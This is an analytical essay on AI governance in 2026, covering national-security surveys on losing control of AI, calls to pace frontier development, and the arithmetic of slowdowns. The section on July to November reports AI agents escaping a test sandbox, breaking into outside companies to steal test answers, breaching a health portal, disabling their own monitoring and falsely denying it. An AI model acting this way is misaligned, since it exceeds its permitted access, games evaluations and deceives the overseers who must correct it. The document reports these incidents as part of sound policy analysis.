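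Anthropic's bill would put a judge between the government and the company. According to Transformer, Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

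The standard of proof matters more than the wording on state laws. After its April tests, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems. A strict licensing law would hold the model back until better tests showed it was safe. Anthropic's bill would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophe, which it could hardly do from a result like that. AISI needed until December to publish results from a much harder network, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models. If testers are usually this far behind, requiring the government to prove danger will seldom block a model in time, while requiring developers to prove safety will block many models that turn out to be harmless.

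Evaluators inside a company could shorten the delay. Anthropic gives six staff of the testing organisation METR access much like an employee's, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

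Independent testing has support well beyond the two companies, including from MI6 in December and from many security and policy practitioners in surveys that summer. But METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. An examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank cannot choose its examiner. METR's staff can warn the public that a model is dangerous, but they cannot stop Anthropic from releasing it. Their findings would be much more useful if a regulator or a court could act on them, but that requires a law Congress has not passed.

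## Summer 2026: what security and policy experts say in surveys

While the White House was setting up its testing programme, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, was asking national security practitioners what they expected of AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 September, reports the answers 111 people gave between 30 April and 15 July. Before its publication, evidence of what security officials thought about losing control of AI came mostly from the few who spoke in public, such as Alex Younger and David van Weel at CogX.

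IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and recruited others whom participants suggested. It offered $150 for completing the survey, which had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. The respondents include former under secretaries and retired generals, and 87 per cent serve or have served in the American government.

IST reports that 47 per cent of the respondents with government service had served in the Defense Department. That is about 45 people, or 41 per cent of all respondents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, gave the share as nearly half. Only about 20 respondents had worked for an intelligence agency, so the survey covers officials and policy specialists better than it covers spies.

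### The chance of losing control

IST asked respondents for the probability that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent and clustered towards the two ends, so the median poorly represents what a typical respondent believes.

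The wording may explain some of this spread. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes the same event as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". That is close to what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control. Without those words, the description might also cover an agent that ignores its user for a few hours.

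Other answers suggest that most respondents had in mind something milder than human extinction. Only 26 per cent thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. If roughly the same people answered each question, at least three in five put the chance of loss of control at 10 per cent or more but the chance of such a catastrophe below 10 per cent (87 − 26 = 61).

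IST's own staff misreported the result. According to the press release, "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33 per cent was the median probability that respondents gave, which doesn't show how many of them expected the event to happen. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years, although half of them had put the probability at 33 per cent or lower.

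### Timelines and acceptable risk

The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032, and 80 per cent expected them by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people thought it would never follow. Thirty-nine per cent of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, and the same share doubted it.

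Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to professional forecasters' predictions. But one of the two forecasts they cite, from the prediction website Metaculus, is about the first "weakly general" AI system, a much lower bar than human-level ability in every domain. The respondents' dates may also be rough. IST asked each person for the years by which an event had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening, and 17 people gave years that were out of order. Two more gave them in exact reverse, probably by mistake. IST kept everyone's middle date.

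The press release opens with a different result, that a majority of national security experts see the risk of an AI catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. IST calculated this by comparing each person's answers to two questions, and only 56 people gave definite answers to both. About 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The majority therefore depends on the nine people whose estimate matched their limit. A heading in the report's appendix wrongly states that most experts place the risk *above* their limit.

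Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang guessed that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of disaster above 10 per cent. In IST's survey, 12 per cent of respondents said society should accept a catastrophic risk of 20 per cent or more in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Another 35 per cent set the limit below 1 per cent, and 24 per cent felt too uncertain to name one. The guess therefore fits a minority of these practitioners, though a president needs only a few advisers, who could all come from that minority.

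### Who wants regulation

Press accounts of the survey often give two other figures, 93 per cent in favour of regulation and 85 per cent in favour of early oversight. Both come from optional cybersecurity questions that only 42 people answered. About 39 of them wanted some kind of regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks, and about 35 wanted oversight in place before AI systems gain certain hacking abilities.

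Darth Sahara (2026), in the Russian news report *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей*, attributes the 85 per cent to national security experts in general. The headline also changes the demand to oversight before companies deploy their models. That rule might miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally, whereas oversight based on a model's abilities would cover it.

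IST's press release described the 93 per cent as supporting "mandatory regulations", but the 42 disagreed about the form regulation should take: 36 per cent chose federal minimum rules combined with rules for each industry, 31 per cent chose industry rules alone, and 26 per cent chose mandatory federal requirements for every industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported this split accurately but did not mention how few people had answered.

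Respondents were more divided on the questions that IST put to everyone. In AI development, 38 per cent wanted an even balance between speed and safety, 32 per cent preferred safety and 29 per cent preferred speed. The three-point gap between safety and speed amounts to about three people, though IST's chief executive and the retired general Jack Shanahan call the result a tilt toward caution in their foreword. It is more telling that only 2 per cent strongly prioritised speed, although Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon in a January memorandum that "speed wins".

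Specific prohibitions did much better than general caution:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI may not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| AI may not conduct cyber operations on its own | 67% |
| AI may not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
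| AI may not take part in mass surveillance | 52% |

The last two bans are close to the limits that Anthropic refused to drop from its Pentagon contract. Both have majority support among the security practitioners surveyed, but less than any other ban IST reports.

Respondents had little faith in institutions. Asked for the biggest gaps in America's defences against AI threats, 59 per cent chose speed of response and 48 per cent chose legal and regulatory frameworks. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still", one wrote. Others complained that the government cannot test AI systems itself and must rely on what companies tell it, which might let the companies shape policy for profit. None of the 42 people in the cybersecurity group was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 48 per cent said doing so depended entirely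 on how the system was built and deployed.

These doubts help explain why about three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation as an effective safeguard against catastrophe. International coordination came last, yet 61 per cent wanted America to seek arms control agreements on AI weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed.

### How much weight 111 answers can bear

If IST had drawn its 111 people at random from a list of every American security practitioner, the usual margin of error for a result near 50 per cent would be 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 111), or about 9 percentage points either way. In the survey, 52 per cent wanted to ban AI from mass surveillance, so the share across the profession could then be anywhere between 43 and 61 per cent.

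Results from the smaller groups would be even less precise. With 42 people, a result of 93 per cent means the true figure could be anywhere from about 81 to 98 per cent, which is still a large majority. Among 56 people, 61 per cent put the risk at or above their own limit, but the true figure could be as low as 48 per cent, which is less than a majority.

IST did not draw names at random, and the people who took part may differ from those who didn't. These margins leave out that source of error, which is probably the larger one. About 97 respondents put the chance of loss of control at 10 per cent or more. If none of the other 239 people invited agreed with them, the true share among all 350 would be 28 per cent, and if all of them agreed it would be 96 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the answers of a third of the group can establish little about the rest.

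The participants were unusually involved with AI, since 85 per cent work on its risks or opportunities in their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who think AI is an important policy issue. This doesn't necessarily make the sample too pessimistic, because enthusiasts for military AI also think AI is important.

The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey. It organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it benefits from evidence that security officials are frightened. Its head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, called the results a "wake up call" in the press release and recommended policies at the launch. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys, advised on the questions. Several results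 are also inconvenient for a campaign against superintelligence, including the low estimates of extinction risk and the near tie between speed and safety. IST's public statements are harder to defend than its data. Most of the errors in those statements make the respondents sound more alarmed or more united than they were, although nothing suggests that the funder asked for this.

The survey opened three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and closed days before news broke that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked real systems. Tkeshelashvili expects that those incidents would have influenced the answers if respondents had known about them. They might well have raised estimates of the risk of losing control, but only a second survey of the same people could show by how much.

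### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, ran a survey at almost the same time, from 30 April to 16 June. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses from CFR's members and from foreign policy institutes abroad, though only 237 people answered every section. Of those who gave details about themselves, 84 per cent lived in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older. Respondents were more likely to claim strong knowledge of international relations (73 per cent) than of AI (39 per cent).

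Only 5 per cent of respondents, or about a dozen people, expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep pace with AI. The question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, was about institutions "in different countries" by 2035, so the answers are not judgements of Congress in 2026. Respondents could also choose a middle option, for institutions that neither lag nor keep pace, so the other 95 per cent did not all predict failure. More than 80 per cent expected international governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035.

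CFR's questionnaire listed seven events, including a serious AI accident, a binding treaty and a war scare between America and China, and asked how much each would shift the respondent's forecast "if it occurred within the next three years". More than 70 per cent said that an accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70 per cent said the same of a treaty. In its summary, CFR wrote that over 70 per cent of respondents consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but the questionnaire did not ask which trigger was most likely. Respondents could expect an accident to make governance more coherent without considering it the most likely trigger.

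Experts could be expected to say that a treaty would help, since a treaty is already a form of coherent governance. An accident could just as easily lead governments to blame each other as to cooperate. Only 9 per cent of the experts expected an accident to have minimal consequences for governance, and more than 60 per cent thought it would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. They expected protests to matter less, with 44 per cent saying large demonstrations against AI would make governance more coherent and 35 per cent expecting them to have little effect.

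Respondents to the two surveys agreed on some points where the questions were similar. In IST's survey, 54 per cent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between America and China, and 7 per cent thought AI would lower it. CFR's respondents likewise expected military AI to make a war between great powers more likely. Both groups also worried about regulatory capture. Critics of licensing had cited that risk in 2023 as a reason for less regulation, but most of these respondents want the government to do more. Some of IST's respondents suggested instead that the government should hire or train enough experts of its own to check what companies say.

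### Are AI researchers more worried, or less?

The best-known survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One version of their question about catastrophe asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

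That sample was also self-selected. About 20,000 researchers received invitations, and roughly one in seven took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought they were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in doom. The survey team checked for bias in who responded, which small surveys usually can't do. In its *FAQ*, published in October 2025, AI Impacts promised results from a 2024 round "soon".

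In a small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience at a Harvard University event almost the same question before the speakers began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, around ten times the AI authors' figure. The researchers attribute the difference largely to who chose to attend, but also to small changes in the question and more than two years of progress in AI.

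| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security practitioners, 2026 | AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| Security practitioners, 2026 | AI causing human extinction within 50 years | Most said below 1% |
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same question as the AI authors | Median 40–60% |

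The 33 per cent and 5 per cent figures don't show that security practitioners are much more worried than scientists, because losing control of an AI system is a far broader event than extinction. The two extinction questions are the closest match, and their figures suggest that security practitioners are less worried. But the AI authors' question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no time limit, and these differences in wording could account for the whole gap.

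Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a June 2026 MIT survey in which 272 international AI experts named information and national security as two of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI over the next five years. IST's respondents ranked automated disinformation second among AI threats to America, after misuse by adversaries. The professions seem to agree, though the MIT survey compared sectors and IST's compared threats.

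### Differences within and between professions

A fair comparison would require asking everyone the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute does something similar with a panel that answers monthly questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the panel's members, and the institute also surveys the public. In a recent round, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, so the panel can also track whether people change their minds.

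Even this panel's organisers have mistaken a share of people for a probability. They asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path, and the average answer was 23 per cent. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after critics objected. IST's press release made the reverse mistake by presenting its 33 per cent figure, a probability, as a share of people.

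Judging by the available numbers, people seem to differ more within professions than between them. Half of the AI authors in 2023 put the risk at 5 per cent or less. For the mean to reach 16.2 per cent, the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent, so the two halves were at least 22 points apart on average. The median AI author and the median security practitioner differed by about 4 or 5 points on their closest pair of questions. That gap might be wider if the questions were worded identically, but it would have to be several times wider to match the disagreement among the AI authors.

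CFR's respondents were also divided on whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Forty-six per cent expected a few and 54 per cent expected dozens, with only 10 per cent near the middle of the scale. Answers differed widely by age, with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 expecting a few, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. A survey of mostly younger foreign policy experts might have found a majority expecting a few.

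Some differences between professions may still be real. Melissa Hopkins, who advises on emerging technology at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said at IST's launch event that security practitioners agreed more about the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons than did the people she talks to who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. In IST's survey, 70 per cent of those who answered the biology questions thought AI was already adding to the danger or would within three years. But only 25 people took that part of the survey, and Hopkins was comparing their answers with what she had heard in conversations.

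IST's published results do not show whether defence officials gave different estimates from diplomats or intelligence officers. The institute has invited other researchers to analyse its data, and their work might answer this, but only if the differences are large. About 45 respondents had served in the Defense Department and 66 had not, so a gap of less than about 19 points could easily be due to chance, even in a random sample.

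## July to November 2026: calls to slow down, and the replies

The Institute for Security and Technology closed its survey of security practitioners on 15 July 2026. Six days later OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a test of hacking ability, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They stole the test answers from the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models and code.

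The theft did little economic damage. But Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The two models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, which OpenAI then deactivated. Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause training.

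About a week later Anthropic announced that its models had also got into real computer systems at three organisations during tests. Both companies paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

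By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

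The known harm puts these incidents at the mild end of Stix and colleagues' scale. The figure of 19 includes only what OpenAI found and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often agents misbehave. The delays are more worrying than the damage, because people can correct AI's mistakes as they go along only if somebody notices them in time. In one case the victim knew before the developer did, and in another the victim knew nothing for about three months.

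### What the July letter asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later more than 1,300. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and Summer Yue, whose agent had deleted her emails in February. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

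The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked Washington to back international work on the tools, both technical and political, that pacing automated AI development would require. The request concerns AI that builds AI, so it would not obviously affect a hospital's chatbot or a soldier's translation software.

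The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. Some news reports made the letter sound more urgent. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC11, presented it as a plea to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

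The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories to stop certain training runs immediately. The 2026 proposal would let those runs continue while governments and companies worked out how to measure the speed of progress, who may order a slowdown, and how participants could check that the others were complying. This would fix a weakness of the earlier letter, which asked for a verifiable pause when nobody had the means to verify one. It would also let the signatories' employers carry on as before. The option to slow down will come too late if the tools take two years to build and AI research becomes largely automated in one.

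The statement doesn't specify what should trigger a slowdown. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that developers pause together when tests find dangerous abilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought a laboratory should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. This approach ties a pause to evidence about a particular model, but companies would still have to agree on how much danger is sufficient. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have passed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the break-in passed that threshold when Nolan wrote about it.

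John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools without waiting for the US government. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further than the statement he signed, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

Sceptics suspected other motives. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't believe the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, replied to such suspicions in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that every signatory he knew was sincere, and that critics may prefer to suspect hype because the alternative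 is disturbing. He is probably right about the people he knows, but a sincere engineer can still sign a statement that is convenient for the company, and the companies gave up nothing on the day they endorsed this one.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but were trying to build it first because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

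Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), while the company was reportedly preparing to list at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as an advertisement for Anthropic's product. His post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had alarmed the public without saying what anyone should do. Coxon had urged laboratory researchers to "call for different conditions", but that advice applied to only a few thousand people, and he did not specify the conditions.

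Two senior colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that the company has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees are more worried.

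Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about three years away. Hubinger confirmed the fear but allowed ten years. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical AI researcher put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question specified losing control of AI. Those questions, like the ones in the 2023 survey, had no deadline, so Hubinger expects at least as much danger in one decade as the typical respondent expected in the whole future. Nobody can check his number, which is a personal judgement, but he is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan.

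On 12 September, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Less than seven weeks earlier, he had signed a letter that asked only for the option to slow down. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to speed up its own development sharply that summer. The second is that in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offers no calculation for this, but readers will be able to compare it with events by September 2027.

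He rejects the idea that he should have supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so he thinks studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of such work would greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is a weaker answer to the rest of the pause letter, whose supporters also wanted governments and outside auditors to use the time. Oversight institutions could have been built without a dangerous model to study, and in 2026 the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for them.

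Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, the technology could cure diseases, and he believes companies can build it safely.

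That last belief fits poorly with Hubinger's statement two months earlier. Both can be true if safe superintelligence is possible and Anthropic hasn't found a way to build it, but then the case for continuing depends on finding one in time. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

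OpenAI's leaders used similar language. In late July Altman said that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, and he told reporters that he had discussed this need with White House officials. In September Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that a race towards self-improving AI was risky, and favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. He also argued that researchers need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, which would mean that a slowdown also delays some safety work. On 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

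### The replies

In late September, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That objection applies to America slowing down by itself, but the July signatories had asked for an international effort because nobody wants to slow down first. Amodei's only unilateral promise was to let evaluators in. Disarmament is also a poor comparison, because an army that waits longer for its next model keeps the models it has.

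The officer could have made a stronger objection. America might build the tools, fail to persuade China to use them, and then face pressure to slow down anyway. The signatories don't say what should happen in that case.

Donald Trump's first reply, on 14 September, was to call fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House, where six firms signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". It commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Axios summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether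 to make the commitments binding.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He had moved from denying the danger to accepting it in general terms.

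None of this directly meets the July request. Audits may catch careless companies, but they don't let a careful company slow down without falling behind. Trump's condition about China is more promising than it sounds, because a slowdown that bound both countries could satisfy it. The White House had also agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline helps after something has gone wrong and doesn't limit how fast either country builds.

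On 4 September the state legislators who had led the writing of three AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Congress had passed no law on the subject, which gave them a reason to turn to the companies. The employees had a reason to ask the government to build the tools instead, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition laws meant to stop cartels.

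Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, warned that alarm about AI can entrench American laboratories, much as critics of licensing had argued in 2023. O'Callahan's point about sincerity doesn't answer this, because honest people can also write rules that protect incumbents. But alarm that benefits these laboratories may still be justified. A country that fears dependence on three Californian companies might even welcome a slowdown if the terms let others catch up.

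The Council on Foreign Relations published almost the opposite criticism of Anthropic's June report on self-improving AI. The council called Anthropic "absolutely right" to issue a warning, but argued that the company had understated the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology. The council took the request more seriously than the other respondents did. If the barriers are that high, the important question is how much time each kind of slowdown could provide.

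### If one company slows down

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and drops to half speed, while the rival continues at full speed. The rival closes the gap by half a month every month and catches up after 12. By then the leader has done six months' worth of development, so it has had six extra months to test and repair its models. If it stops completely, the rival catches up in six months, and the leader has again had six extra months for testing and repairs.

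A leader that slows down alone gains only as much extra time as its lead, whatever speed it slows to. If it leads by L months and slows to a fraction r of full speed, the lead lasts L/(1 − r) months. A fraction 1 − r of that time is extra, so the extra time is always L months. Once the lead is gone, it can stay cautious with its own models, but somebody else will be building the most capable one.

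The gap between American companies is small. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by May an OpenAI model had also completed the first of the British institute's simulated network attacks. If the gap is generally a month or two, one company holding back would give the world only that much extra time.

A company that is more careful than its rivals loses customers, staff and investors to them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that takes full precautions while others don't is more likely to lose. The public gains if the careful company's model would have caused a disaster, but may lose if a less careful company takes the lead. To stay careful, the company needs a long lead or very patient shareholders.

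Amodei puts more hope in setting an example. He describes a "race to the top", in which good practices attract recruits and customers until competitors copy them, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. OpenAI followed Anthropic in adopting embedded evaluators, which supports his view. But evaluators barely slow a company down, so the spread of such practices is weak evidence that a rival would copy Anthropic if it delayed a model by six months.

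### If all American companies slow down

Axios describes the competition between AI laboratories as a prisoner's dilemma. A law that set the same limit for every American developer would change the payoffs for all of them at once, because none would have to fear losing to a domestic rival.

A limit would benefit the leading company most, because it would be harder to overtake, and Chatham House's worry about entrenchment applies here. Challengers would lose their chance to catch up, unless the rule set a ceiling that every company could approach instead of slowing each one by the same proportion. Investors could lose a great deal, since Axios estimates that companies whose value is tied to AI make up about 40 per cent of the American stock market. A careful government would have to be ready for share prices to fall on the day it announced the limit.

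Casper and Mindermann estimate that the best open-weight models lag by 3 to 12 months. If the most advanced Chinese developers are about that far behind American ones, an American slowdown would gain the same amount of time. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but only the top of that range would reach even one year.

That estimate assumes that the followers keep up their speed, but they might slow down too. A laboratory that learns partly by copying the leader has less to copy when the leader slows. Suppose America, six months ahead, drops to half speed and China therefore drops to three-quarters. China gains only a quarter of a month each month, so the lead lasts 24 months, and 12 of those are extra. Controls on chip exports could also slow China, which helps explain why Amodei wants to keep them. His plan for American companies is stronger than the Pentagon's phrase about disarmament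 suggests, as long as the lead is real and China's speed depends partly on America's.

This version can hold only if Congress or some other authority makes it lawful and compulsory, and if inspectors inside the companies can detect violations. It also needs a definition of speed that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Officials would then have to decide what to do when the lead ran out. If they let the companies go back to full speed, the two countries would be racing with almost no gap between them, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the most corner-cutting.

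### If America and China both slow down

If America and China agreed to slow down, the extra time would depend on their lead over whoever is next, not on America's lead over China. The next developer could be a laboratory in a third country or a group with a downloaded model and enough chips to improve it. Such an agreement might well give researchers the year or two that Amodei wants.

The bargain would be unequal even if both sides slowed equally. If China reaches each new level of ability six months after America at full speed, it would reach it 12 months after America at half speed. If the lead brings military power, the slowdown gives America that advantage for twice as long, and China would probably want something in return. The obvious request is access to advanced chips, but Amodei wants Washington to hold firm on export controls while seeking an agreement with China, and he may have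 to choose between the two.

Both countries gain from a slowdown if the danger is as large as Hubinger thinks, and other countries become safer without giving anything up. Patients waiting for new treatments lose. Amodei, who expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, takes that loss seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI turns out to be much easier to control than the pessimists expect, delayed treatments could be the largest effect of the slowdown.

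For an agreement, both governments must fear the technology more than they fear each other and have some way to catch cheating. Anthropic had pointed to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details. There is a little more agreement among scientists. Researchers from American organisations, Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory jointly wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), on the minimum safeguards for AI that does AI research. So scientists in both countries can at least describe the problem in the same terms, though they can't commit their governments to anything.

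### The November lawsuit

Some people wanted more than a slower pace. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to bar superintelligent models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking for an order to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

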